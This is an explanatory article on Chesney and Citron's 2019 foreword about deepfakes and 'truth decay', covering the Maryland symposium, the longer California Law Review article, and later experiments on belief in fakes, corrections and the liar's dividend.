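# Chesney and Citron's "21st Century-Style Truth Decay": deepfakes, shared facts and free expression

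## The 2019 foreword and the longer article behind it

Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron's *21st Century-Style Truth Decay* (2019) is a short foreword to a group of essays on deepfakes in the *Maryland Law Review*. Its subtitle is "Deep Fakes and the Challenge for Privacy, Free Expression, and National Security". Chesney held a chair at the University of Texas School of Law and had co-founded Lawfare, a website about law and national security. Citron, a privacy scholar, taught at the University of Maryland's law school at the time of the symposium that led to the essays, and had moved to Boston University by late 2019.

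The foreword grew out of a much longer article by the same pair, *Deep Fakes: A Looming Challenge for Privacy, Democracy, and National Security* (2019), published in the *California Law Review* ("the California article"). It contains their full argument about what deepfakes do to public life, including the "liar's dividend", their name for the benefit a wrongdoer gains when awareness of deepfakes makes genuine evidence easier to dismiss.

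### Deepfakes and truth decay

A deepfake is realistic audio, video or imagery made or altered with machine learning so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. In *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* (2019), one of the Maryland essays, law professors Mary Anne Franks and Ari Ezra Waldman explain that the word combines "deep learning", a kind of machine learning, and "fake".

Chesney and Citron note that the label "deepfake" was first applied to videos that put celebrities' faces into pornography. They extend it to "the full range of hyper-realistic digital falsification of images, video, and audio". Taken literally, that is broader than the definition above, since it would cover a faked event with no identifiable person in it. It still excludes their opening example, because the fakes were of poor quality. In 2018 someone altered a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the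 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, so that she seemed to tear up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. Chesney and Citron present the fakes as an early example of what better tools would allow people to do more convincingly.

They worried most about the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which pits two neural networks against each other. The generator produces samples that imitate a collection of real images or sounds, and the discriminator scores how convincing each one is. The generator uses the scores to adjust and produces another batch. After many rounds, the fakes become hard to tell from the originals. GANs were the prominent method at the time. Later image and video generators mostly work in other ways, but little of the legal argument depends on the technique.

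"Truth decay" has a separate history. Jennifer Kavanagh and Michael Rich (2018), in *Truth Decay*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, used the term for four connected trends in American political and civil discourse over the previous two decades:

- people disagree more about facts, and about how to interpret facts and data;
- the line between opinion and fact has blurred;
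- opinion and personal experience have grown in volume relative to fact, and so in influence;
- trust in once-respected sources of factual information has fallen.

Chesney and Citron use "truth decay" more loosely than RAND and offer no comparable list of trends. In the abstract of the California article, they write that the marketplace of ideas "already suffers from truth decay". (The marketplace of ideas is the theory that truth tends to win when ideas compete without government interference.) They attribute this decay to the way online networks interact with people's cognitive biases, whereas RAND's definition describes only symptoms. They also treat lost trust, one of RAND's four trends, as a separate condition, writing that "truth decay and trust decay" together leave more room for authoritarian rule. Two of RAND's trends concern the place of opinion in public life, on which a forged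 recording has little direct bearing, so it would be a mistake to read the foreword's title as referring to all four.

### From blog post to law review

Chesney and Citron reworked this material several times for different readers. The first version was a February 2018 post on Lawfare, which began with harms to individuals and then turned to threats to national security and democracy. Some of its sentences reappear word for word in the California article, including one that recalls Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's warning about falsely shouting fire in a crowded theatre.

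Chesney's entry for *Deep Fakes* on SSRN, an online repository for working papers, dates the draft to 14 July 2018 and its posting to 21 July. A shorter essay for foreign-policy readers, *Deep Fakes and the New Disinformation War*, appeared in *Foreign Affairs* on 18 December 2018. The Maryland symposium took place on 1 February 2019. The foreword has been in the Maryland law school's online repository since 26 August 2019, and the University of Texas School of Law dates the final version of *Deep Fakes* to 15 October.

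So the foreword appeared a little before the finished California article, though a year after the draft. The phrase "truth decay" is in the California article's abstract and SSRN keywords, and the symposium had used it as its title half a year before the foreword went online, so the foreword does not mark the point where Chesney and Citron turned to the subject.

The Maryland symposium in turn influenced the California article. In the article's acknowledgements, Chesney and Citron thank the symposium audience for feedback and list five of the panellists among the people who made helpful suggestions.

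### The symposium

Maryland Law Review (2019) described the event in its programme as "inspired in part" by the California article, then forthcoming, and promised a broader look at "the full array of implications". Chesney and Citron gave the keynote on their article, and three panels followed.

The first panel, on privacy, included Woodrow Hartzog, Franks, Waldman and Jessica Silbey. University of Maryland's *Legal Scholars Dive into Implications of Deep Fakes* (2019), a news report on the day, also lists Suzanne Dunn of the University of Ottawa. The speakers on the second panel, which covered intellectual property, platforms and free expression, were Stacey Dogan, Olivier Sylvain, Kate Klonick and Thomas Kadri. The third panel, on national security, included Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution, Quinta Jurecic of Lawfare and Alan Rozenshtein of the University of Minnesota.

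Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn and other online platforms, paid for the symposium. The main legal change Citron proposed that day would have narrowed the protection such platforms have. This is at least some evidence that the agenda was not tailored to the sponsor's interests.

In the keynote, Citron asked the audience to imagine a fake video of a chief executive taking drugs or soliciting a child prostitute, which surfaces the night before the company's shares go on sale. The University of Maryland reported that she went through laws that might apply, such as those against fraud and impersonating officials, and called the law "a modest and blunt tool". She also said that she and Chesney did not "have clear answers", and gave that as the reason for bringing the other speakers together.

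Three essays came out of the day, and *Maryland Law Review* printed them after the foreword in Volume 78, Issue 4 (2019). Franks and Waldman attack the traditional free-speech case against regulation. In *Drawing Trump Naked*, Kadri argues that the right of publicity, a person's legal control over commercial use of their likeness, needs to be curbed for the sake of public discourse. In *The Upside of Deep Fakes*, Silbey and Hartzog look for good that might come of the technology. All five writers had sat on the first two panels. Nobody from the national security panel contributed an essay, although "National Security" stayed in the foreword's title. BU Law's *Truth Decay* listing includes another talk, "Deep Fakes: A Trademark Perspective", that matches none of the published essays.

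### What the foreword does

The foreword begins on page 882 of the volume and is at most ten pages long, because the essay by Franks and Waldman begins on page 892.

The foreword opens with the symposium's date, title and purpose. Chesney and Citron write that scholars and advocates met to discuss deepfakes and the challenges they pose to privacy, civil liberties, national security and "civic trust". They then thank three editors of the journal, Meredith Storm, Alexandra Botsaris and Caroline Covington.

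According to the second paragraph, Chesney and Citron told the three editors about their work in the spring of 2018, soon after the Lawfare post and before the SSRN draft, and the editors decided to devote the whole symposium to it. The authors note that other topics in internet law were making more headlines at the time, including the public's loss of trust in social media companies and the steady run of data breaches. They credit the editors with foresight and cite news from the weeks after the symposium as proof, without naming an event. They then thank the journal's staff for gathering people with different perspectives on privacy, free expression, intellectual property and national security, a list that closely follows the three panels.

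Chesney and Citron follow these preliminaries with what they call "our foreword to the symposium papers". It introduces other people's work, and two of those writers, Franks and Waldman, take a far harder line on free speech than Chesney and Citron do in the California article.

### How the California article compares

The California article is 68 pages long, roughly seven times the foreword's maximum length, and Chesney and Citron intended it as the first thorough survey of its subject. According to its contents list, about ten pages explain the technology and how it spreads, fewer than three cover its benefits, about fifteen cover its harms, and more than thirty, the largest share, cover possible responses.

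The longer article argues that trying to control deepfake technology at its source will fail. Chesney and Citron reason that a dangerous technology stays in few hands only while it depends on a scarce input, and that control works best when that input is physical, like the plutonium in a nuclear weapon. Deepfakes need only know-how and data, and researchers and companies have their own reasons to share both. A *New York Times* reporter had already used a free program, FakeApp, to put his face on the actor Chris Pratt's body, using 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of Pratt. The result was only semi-realistic, and he needed help from someone experienced to make a convincing one.

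The authors take the benefits of deepfakes seriously but discuss them only briefly. A teacher could alter the dialogue of a war film to teach students the laws of war. People who have lost their speech to ALS, a paralysing nerve disease, could speak again in their own voice.

Chesney and Citron have stronger evidence for harm to individuals than for harm to society. Individuals were already being abused when they wrote. A Reddit forum for fake sex videos of celebrities had drawn more than 100,000 users before it closed, and one man described making a video of a former schoolmate from about 380 photographs on her social media accounts. For harm to society, Chesney and Citron rely on imagination and analogy. They list eleven scenarios, from a politician taking a bribe to officials announcing a missile strike on Los Angeles. The real events they cite did not involve deepfakes. Russian operatives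 stole and doctored documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign in France in 2017, and an employee's mistake set off a false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018. These cases show that deception and false alarms can do damage, but in 2019 any estimate of how much a convincing video would add was still a forecast.

A deepfake can do harm without fooling people for long if it appears at what Chesney and Citron call a "decisional chokepoint", a short window in which someone must make an irreversible decision. One example is an election. Another is the draft in which professional sports teams pick new players, where a compromising clip may cost an athlete millions even if everyone doubts it a week later. Chesney and Citron modelled the draft example on a 2016 case that involved a genuine video.

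The California article gives only a page or two of its 68 to each of its two claims about public knowledge, that deepfakes wear away the shared facts on which debate depends and that they help liars deny genuine evidence. These claims have since become the best-known part of the work, but in the article they are two items in a long list that also includes blackmail, diplomacy and battlefield deception.

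Chesney and Citron discuss many remedies without overselling any. They doubt that detection software will keep up, and quote the forensics expert Hany Farid's view that a conclusive test was "decades away". They reject a general ban and favour liability for particular harms, and they see defamation as one of the more promising routes. They would also change Section 230, the US statute that protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post. A platform would keep this protection only if it could show it had taken "reasonable steps" to prevent illegal use. To limit overreaction by platforms, they suggest an expiry date for the change, caps on damages, and a rule that victims must notify the platform before they sue.

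The authors consider federal agencies weak candidates for policing deepfakes. The Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive commerce, but most political fakes aren't commercial. The Federal Communications Commission appears to lack authority over social media content, and the Federal Election Commission mainly regulates campaign finance. Because US courts can seldom reach foreign culprits, the authors recommend that the president declare a new national emergency over foreign attempts to inject falsehoods into American politics, which would allow economic sanctions.

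They also predict that companies will offer an "immutable life log", though they would rather not see it flourish. Customers would pay a company to record their movements and surroundings around the clock so that they could disprove a fake. Employers might start to require life logs, and people who declined would look as if they had something to hide.

The remaining difference is in the titles, where the foreword has "Free Expression" and both the California article and the symposium have "Democracy". The texts give little evidence that Chesney and Citron had changed their minds. They already discuss free expression in the California article, spending about four pages on the objections to a ban and returning to the subject when they discuss election lies and platform liability. They also keep democracy in the foreword, listing "civic trust" among the first things the symposium met to discuss.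 It seems more likely that they chose the foreword's title to fit the essays it introduces, since two of the three have free speech or public discourse in their titles.

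## How convincing fakes add to disagreement about facts

Chesney and Citron make two claims about public knowledge, and the simpler is that people will see a convincing fake and believe it. In *Deep Fakes*, they argue that democratic debate works best when it starts from shared facts. Without them, people get stuck on questions such as whether climate change is real and never get to what to do about it. Deepfakes would make this worse by giving each group manufactured evidence for what it already believes.

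### From production to failed correction

Chesney and Citron's account has five stages: production, posting, spread, acceptance and correction.

Convincing fake footage once required a film studio or a well-funded intelligence agency, but it is getting cheaper to make. At the Council on Foreign Relations' public panel *Deep Fakes and the Next Generation of Influence Operations*, Chesney predicted that people without the skills to make deepfakes would soon buy them as a service, much as they could already rent a cyberattack on the dark web.

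A generation ago, a few broadcasters and publishers decided what reached a mass audience, and they could reject a dubious tape. Now people can post online without an editor's approval. Platforms remove some illegal content and some that breaks their own rules, but they do much less to screen for accuracy.

Three tendencies then help the fake to spread. In an information cascade, people stop relying on what they know and go by what others seem to have established. Everyone who passes the claim on makes it look better supported to the next person, even if nobody has checked it. People also notice, remember and share negative and novel information more readily, which favours a scandal over a routine speech. And they are drawn to material that confirms their views, while platforms' algorithms show them more of what their friends have endorsed. Chesney and Citron call the result a filter bubble.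 They group all three tendencies under cognitive bias, but following other people's judgement is often sensible, so a cascade can spread a falsehood widely without anyone being especially foolish.

People accept a fake most easily when it suits them. They tend to read ambiguous evidence as support for their side and ignore evidence against it, a habit psychologists call confirmation bias. In *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Citron (2019) told the House Intelligence Committee that audio and video are also persuasive because they make people feel like first-hand witnesses who don't need to trust anyone else's account. She noted that even the US Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that a video of a car chase settled the facts without a trial.

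Finally, corrections come late or reach the wrong people. Chesney and Citron cite a study of Facebook users in which people who had read a false story almost never read a fact-check of it. The people who did read fact-checks had not seen the false story.

Chesney and Citron base their claim that falsehood spreads better than truth on a 2018 study in *Science* by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral. They describe it as covering 126,000 news stories on Twitter that fact-checking sites had rated true or false. Users were 70% more likely to retweet the false ones, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the accounts that started them. Bots shared both kinds at the same rate, so the difference came from people. False stories drew replies expressing surprise and disgust, which fits the idea that novelty drives sharing. But people share things they don't believe, and the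 sample left out any story that no fact-checker had examined. The finding also concerns false news in general, so it doesn't establish that a fake video spreads further than a fake headline.

### Why timing can matter more than belief

Citron's symposium example, a fake video of a chief executive released the night before a share offering, would go through all five stages in a few hours. Someone makes the clip from public footage and posts it that evening. Investors share it because it is shocking and they have money at stake. The company denies it, but a guilty executive would deny it too, and nobody can complete a forensic analysis by morning.

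Even investors who doubt the video have reason to hold back or offer less if they see a small chance that it is real or suspect that other buyers will believe it. If the company had planned to sell ten million new shares at $20 and now has to accept $17, it raises $170 million instead of $200 million. The share price may recover if an expert exposes the fake three days later, but the gain goes to whoever bought the shares, and the company does not get its $30 million back. This is why Citron told Congress that debunking the video "in a few days" would not help. A company might be able to postpone the sale, an option she did not discuss, but delay also has drawbacks.

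An election works the same way, except that it cannot be postponed. The attacker has to release the fake early enough for it to circulate before the vote, but too late for the candidate to disprove it. The race also has to be close, as it was in the example Citron gave the committee.

The 2017 leak from Emmanuel Macron's campaign shows how much can go wrong for the attacker. In the California article, Chesney and Citron blame the leak's failure on poor tradecraft, dull material and a release early enough for Macron's team and the press to point out the flaws. The team had also planted false documents in its own systems, which made the whole cache less trustworthy. *Deepfakes and the New Disinformation War*, their essay for foreign-policy readers, also credits a French law that bans election coverage in the 44 hours before a vote. That explanation is in tension with the one about early release,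 since a blackout that stops journalists from spreading a leak also stops them from debunking it.

Chesney and Citron apply the same reasoning to governments in their national security claim. They accept that the intelligence agencies of capable states can judge how much weight to give a suspicious recording, but they worry that a fake will inflame the public and leave the government with fewer options. If one appears during a summit, a leader may find it politically impossible to sign an agreement that looked acceptable the day before. They point to the crisis between Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which hackers may have fuelled by planting invented quotes from Qatar's emir on a Qatari news site. A video would have made the quotes more credible. In an occupied country, a fake of foreign soldiers killing civilians could provoke an attack on real soldiers before anyone had time to investigate.

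In March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, a deepfake circulated in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell his people to surrender. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) calls it a "near miss", largely because its quality was too poor to fool many people.

Harms that do not depend on lasting belief are easier to believe, but they give little support to the broader claim that deepfakes weaken agreement about facts. After the share offering, everyone might agree that the video was fake and that the company had lost money. The election example comes closer to truth decay, because the two sides could keep arguing about whether the fake had decided the result. But for deepfakes to weaken agreement about facts more generally, people would have to keep believing them after the correction,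 or at least let them influence their judgments.

### Belief, repetition and correction in experiments

Early experiments gave little sign that video was especially likely to deceive people. In one British test with 2,005 people, researchers took a fake clip of Barack Obama and cut the ending, which reveals that it is fake. Viewers were more likely to end up unsure than misled.

In autumn 2020, Barari, Lucas and Munger showed 5,724 Americans an imitation Facebook news feed for their study *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. Some feeds contained an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had run for the Democratic presidential nomination that year, presented as a deepfake video, audio, text or a sketch by an impersonator. Other participants saw an attack advertisement or no fake. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research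 finds*, a university news report, gives the deception rates as 42% for video, 44% for audio and 42% for text. The video did not damage opinions of Warren significantly more than the attack advertisement did.

A deepfake and a headline both fooled many people. In a second task, participants tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news clips. Only 21% spotted a fake in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% spotted one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation. Lucas concluded that faked events become less credible as they become more controversial, which limits their power to cause a scandal. This is a problem for Chesney and Citron because nearly all their examples involve something outrageous.

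Later work with easily made fakes is consistent with this. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), an experiment with 443 people, homemade deepfakes created false memories of political scandals and in some cases reduced people's stated intention to vote for the target by up to 20%. The deepfakes were not consistently more effective than plain text.

Looking more closely seems unlikely to protect viewers. CESS, a centre for experimental social science at Nuffield College, Oxford, describes a test in which researchers warned people that one of five videos was altered. Even so, 78% failed to identify it, close to the 80% expected if they had chosen at random.

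People who can't spot a fake need someone else to tell them, and more recent experiments test what happens when they are told. Clark and Lewandowsky ran three, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, and registered their hypotheses in advance. In the first two, people watched a fictional local official apparently confess to taking a bribe. The second compared warnings. Among people who saw the deepfake with no warning, 87% judged him guilty because of what was in the video. This fell to 63% among those reminded that deepfakes exist, and to 47% among those told that this video was one. In a control group, who saw a version with the confession drowned out by a slot machine, it was 10%.

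The third experiment used a newer method, generating the video with AI instead of swapping one actor's face for another's. A vegan influencer appeared to admit eating meat, and 56% of viewers still relied on the video after a specific warning.

Distrust of the warning may be only part of the explanation, since 28 of the 52 people in the first experiment who saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake still used it to find the official guilty. A more serious problem is that the official was fictional. Participants may have treated the confession as part of a story they had been asked to judge, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. The groups in the second experiment were also small, with 34 to 48 people each.

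*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in two much larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Clark and Lewandowsky were among the co-authors, so this is not a fully independent check. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. A warning lowered viewers' ratings of his guilt, but the ratings stayed above those of people who had seen no video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard the witness introduced as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the introduction together removed only about half of the video's effect.

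Psychologists use the term "continued influence effect" for the way false information keeps shaping people's judgement after a clear correction. One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in the story, and people would rather keep the discredited information than accept the gap. This fits the hit-and-run, where the fake witness supplied the only suspect, better than it fits Citron's example of the chief executive, where there is no event to explain without the video. The warning in these experiments also described the content only as "likely to be false", so a participant who kept some suspicion of the politician was not entirely unreasonable.

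Michael Hameleers and three colleagues ran an experiment on the effects of repetition and how long the harm lasts, as Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. In 2021 they followed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands for about a week. American participants saw either a genuine address or a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathising with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. The Dutch deepfake showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate politician, attacking immigrants.

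Viewers found the fakes much less believable than the real speeches, yet they thought worse of both politicians afterwards, and supporters' opinions fell furthest. Seeing the Pelosi clip a second time lowered opinions of her further but did not make the clip any more believable. Fact-checks further reduced belief in the fakes but did not restore viewers' opinions of the politicians. By the end of the week, those opinions had mostly recovered on their own.

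Warnings and fact-checks did some good in all three of these studies, but not enough. None of the studies found a backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens belief in the fake. The results fit the argument about timing better than the one about shared facts. A dip in reputation that lasts a few days could matter a great deal just before a vote, but it is weak evidence that deepfakes leave people with different beliefs about the world. The American participants also did not come to support the riot.

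### The argument that deepfakes change little

Jeffrey Westling put the sceptical case in *Testimony on Deepfakes before the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (2019), a written statement for the hearing at which Citron testified. He worked for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government, and he wanted Congress to educate the public and leave the technology alone.

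Westling's main precedent was Photoshop. In 1990, the year of its first commercial release, *Newsweek* warned that governments with something to hide might no longer need to worry about photographers. Westling argued that society adapted without major legislation. People laughed at botched edits, readers grew wary after scandals over doctored magazine covers, and news organisations adopted codes of ethics to win back trust. He expected society to adapt to fake video in the same way. In May 2019, Facebook users shared a clip of Pelosi millions of times. It had been slowed down to make her seem drunk, and the press coverage that exposed it taught a large audience that video can mislead.

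He also argued that people judge a post by who shared it and whether it fits their views, not by how realistic it looks. In one psychology experiment, almost 30% of participants partly or fully "remembered" a made-up event that researchers had only described to them. Genuine photographs of the crowd at Trump's 2017 inauguration failed to persuade many of his supporters that it was smaller than they had heard. If people's willingness to believe matters more than whether the evidence is a crude fake or a real photograph, making fakes more realistic changes little. Barari and colleagues' results the following year supported this view.

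Westling also used Chesney and Citron's opening example against them. He noted that the fake picture of Emma González had about 5,000 likes and shares before journalists debunked it, while a single tweet exposing it had more than 350,000. But those totals don't show whether the people who believed the fake ever saw the correction, and the Facebook study suggests that many would not have. Chesney and Citron said the picture was debunked quickly because the original was easy to find and the case had national attention. A little-known victim with no original to point to would be worse off.

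In their foreign-policy essay, Chesney and Citron treat political deception as an old problem, citing the misleading American newspaper stories about the sinking of the USS *Maine* in 1898 and *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forged account of a Jewish conspiracy. They say deepfakes combine high quality, persuasive formats and resistance to detection in an unprecedented way. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Chesney described deepfakes as the tip of a "pyramid of persuasiveness", with a much larger mass of crude fakes beneath. He said the crude fakes also do harm, but a deepfake can persuade people even when someone is trying to debunk it.

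Laura Rosenberger of the German Marshall Fund, also on the panel, thought this too dismissive of crude fakes. She pointed to a sped-up video of the reporter Jim Acosta at a White House briefing. Journalists had quickly debunked it by playing it beside the original, but she expected that much of the public believed it anyway.

In experiments, text worked as well as video, which counts against Chesney and Citron's point about persuasive formats. Their point about detection has held up better and may matter more now. The Hameleers deepfakes had small visual glitches and used voice actors, faults that newer tools can avoid, so results from 2020 and 2021 may understate what a good fake can do.

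Evidence from elections has so far given the sceptics more support. Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, concluded that deepfakes did not play the part people had feared in the 2020 US election, partly because there were easier ways to lie. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes and judged the threat of AI-generated election misinformation overblown because cheap fakes were much more common. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, adds that a political deepfake has to be well timed and capture a scattered online audience whose attention moves on quickly.

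Before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, WashU notes, 20,000 residents received a phone call in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice encouraged them not to vote. The number of fakes or calls is a poor measure of how many votes they changed, and a few elections without a visible effect are weak evidence about a rare event. Chesney and Citron wrote that well-timed fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later", but they gave no date, so an election without such an effect can't disprove their prediction. It would be almost as hard to confirm the prediction in a race decided by a few thousand votes.

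## How fakes make genuine recordings easier to deny

Chesney and Citron's second claim about public knowledge is that deepfakes make it easier for liars to deny genuine recordings, even if nobody believes a fake. *Deep Fakes* calls this the liar's dividend and describes it as "different in kind" from the other harms it lists, because the lie is a denial.

Suppose a genuine video of a minister taking a bribe becomes public, and the minister says it is a deepfake. People have heard that software can fake anyone's face and voice, and most of them cannot check the video themselves. Viewers with no strong opinion of him become less sure of what they saw, and supporters who wanted a reason to disbelieve it now have one. The denial can have these effects without anyone making a deepfake. *Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)* (2022) points out that supporters can also raise the doubt on his behalf,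 so they need not wait for him to speak.

A liar could also fabricate a recording that contradicts the accusation. Chesney and Citron consider this riskier because an expert might expose it, but they expect it to happen where the accuser has no access to experts.

Chesney and Citron write that the liar's dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes, because a warning that video may be fake casts doubt on genuine video too. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, a general warning lowered viewers' judgements of guilt without making them any more likely to say that the video was a deepfake. Viewers seem to have given the video less weight without deciding whether it was real. The videos in question were fake, but if people discount genuine confessions in the same way, such warnings would help guilty people.

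In two of the three studies in *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), viewers were most uncertain about unaltered videos.

Education could avoid this problem if it taught people to tell real from fake, and a fair test of that skill has to include real material. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) describes a test with ten deepfake images and five real ones. Someone who had only learned to call everything fake would get ten of the fifteen right but all five real images wrong.

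Journalists face the same doubt before they publish. An editor who receives shocking footage from a stranger and cannot authenticate it quickly must risk either running a fake or holding back a true story. Chesney and Citron predict that some will hold back, partly because activists already try to trap news organisations with stings, and a deepfake would be an effective way to do it. Delay helps the guilty person in genuine footage, who may never need to deny anything if the story is held until after the election or the vote on his appointment.

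### What a recording can prove

The philosopher Don Fallis states the worry more precisely. He argues that a recording informs people about an event only to the extent that the recording is more likely to exist if the event happened than if it didn't. Deepfakes make it more likely that a recording will exist of an event that never happened, so every recording carries less information, including the genuine ones.

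Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 200 ministers took a bribe. If there is a video of bribe-taking for 80% of the guilty ministers and 1% of the innocent ones, 80 videos are genuine and one is fake, so anyone who sees one of them can be about 99% confident that the minister is guilty. If there are videos of 20% of the innocent ministers instead, there are 20 fakes, and confidence falls to 80%.

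The effect is much larger for someone who already trusts the minister. A supporter who thinks there is only a 10% chance that he took a bribe would be about 90% confident that he did after seeing the video when fakes were rare, but only 31% confident now. So a video that would once have convinced both the neutral viewer and the supporter now leaves them on opposite sides, although both have reasoned correctly from their starting points. This split connects the liar's dividend to truth decay more directly than the experiments on belief in fakes do.

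*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar calculation to measure the dividend as the probability a viewer still assigns to a genuine recording being fake. That probability depends on how common the viewer believes fakes to be, so a warning that exaggerates the number of deepfakes would make denial easier even if nobody made any more of them.

Regina Rini, another philosopher, argues that recordings also make ordinary testimony more reliable. People learn about most events from what others tell them, and speakers have reason to be careful if a recording might contradict them. If they can dismiss the recording as fake, they have less reason to be careful, and their accounts become less reliable, even of events nobody filmed.

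Joshua Habgood-Coote replies that trust in recordings always depended on social practices. People could stage or retouch a photograph long before deepfakes, so its value as evidence depended on who took it, who had kept it and what happened to people caught cheating. This is a good reason to doubt that deepfakes will make recordings worthless. It also suggests that a court, which can question the person who made a recording, will cope better than someone who sees an unsourced clip on a phone. But practices take time to adapt, and Rini's worry could be justified in the meantime.

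### Experiments on false denials

The main evidence on whether these denials work comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five survey experiments run with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Of the participants, 11,820 read a text report and 3,467 watched a video.

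Some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw one that the researchers had written. Afterwards they all said how willing they would be to support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. The researchers tested two kinds of false denial:

- "Informational uncertainty" appeals to the general difficulty of knowing what is true. One model was the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad's remark that "You can forge anything these days".
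- "Oppositional rallying" blames the story on the politician's opponents and invites supporters to defend him.

The first and fourth experiments had the same design and compared text with video. The table gives the gain in support, in standard deviations, compared with saying nothing. Political psychologists usually consider 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.

| Denial | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
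|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | no significant gain | no significant gain |
| Oppositional rallying | 0.15 | 0.21 | no significant gain | 0.14 |

In the 2021 text groups, 44% of participants opposed the politician when he said nothing, compared with 32% to 34% when he made either denial. The denials also swayed members of the other party, but on average only from strong disagreement to disagreement.

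A false denial worked against a written story but mostly failed against video. This is a problem for Chesney and Citron, who had video and audio in mind when they argued that fakes make genuine recordings easier to deny. The wording of the denials may explain part of the difference, since a politician facing a text report only had to call it false, while one facing a video had to claim it was a deepfake.

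The exception in 2022 may be a sign of change. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments. But the later experiment also took place just after the midterm elections and used a different survey company. None of the five experiments varied how much participants knew about deepfakes, so they don't test the claim that educating the public makes denial easier.

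The third experiment raises a more serious problem. It compared a claim of misinformation with an apology and a plain denial. Claiming misinformation produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologizing, but it was not reliably better than a plain denial. Politicians have always been able to deny things, so some of the dividend may be support that liars would have gained anyway. However, Schiff and colleagues note that fear of fakes may have made plain denials more effective too.

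The effect on belief is also unclear. In the fifth experiment, which used only text, 44% of participants believed the politician had made the remark when he did not respond, compared with 36% and 35% after the two denials. The earlier experiments that compared denial with silence used a vaguer question and found no significant change. None of these experiments found that a denial reduced trust in the media compared with silence. A single denial can apparently help a politician keep support without making people more cynical about news in general, but the researchers did not test the effect of dozens of denials.

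In the second experiment, the denial raised support by only 0.08 standard deviations, and a fact-check rejecting the denial removed that gain. Without the fact-check, conditions were close to ideal for a liar, because the denial came straight after the story and nobody answered it.

In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (2026), Grohmann, Halle and Appel looked again at video. In early 2024 they recruited 182 people, mostly students, through German-language channels. Each participant saw a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, with the suggestion that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.4 and 4.1 on a seven-point scale, while those who read the apology rated both at 3.0.

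This is a large effect, but an apology also confirms the accusation. The experiment had no group that saw no response, so it can't separate how much lying helped from how much apologizing hurt. Only about a sixth of the effect came from participants thinking that the video was manipulated. Even participants who had read an apology from one of the politicians, Dade Phelan, rated his clip on average as "undecided" between genuine and manipulated.

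A third party can also make the accusation. Hameleers and Marquart (*It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, 2023) showed people a genuine political video about the European Union's Green Deal, then a bogus fact-check that called it either misinformation or a deepfake. Both labels made the video less credible to participants, and the effect lasted for the three days of the study, but neither changed their views on the policy. Participants found the deepfake label less believable than the misinformation label.

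The researchers collected all this evidence by early 2024. AI video has since become much better and more familiar, so the protection that video seemed to give in 2021 has probably weakened.

### Denials outside the laboratory

One of the clearest attempts to use the defence failed. Vlachakis (2026) recounts in *«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI"), written for the Greek site Techblog, that Tesla faced a lawsuit in 2023 over a fatal crash in a car whose self-driving function was on. Tesla's lawyers suggested that statements Elon Musk had made at a conference in 2016 might be deepfakes, because his fame made him a likely target, even though the video had been on YouTube for years. The judge called the argument deeply troubling and ordered Musk to testify under oath.

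In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol blamed AI for a damaging recording, which *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) classes as a perceived deepfake, not an actual one. Many of those who replied to him online distrusted him or told him to stand by his words, and some said he wasn't important enough to fake.

In a more recent case, the person in the video was telling the truth. During the war with Iran in 2026, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video from a café to disprove rumours that he had been killed. At an earlier press conference, a trick of the light had seemed to give him a sixth finger, a familiar flaw in older AI images, so in the café he held up both hands for viewers to count. Vlachakis reports that many users called the video AI-generated anyway. Some asked why his cup stayed full after he drank from it. Others could cite a detection tool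 that wrongly scored the video "96.9% AI", although other tools disagreed. People rejected a genuine recording even though no liar gained from their doubt.

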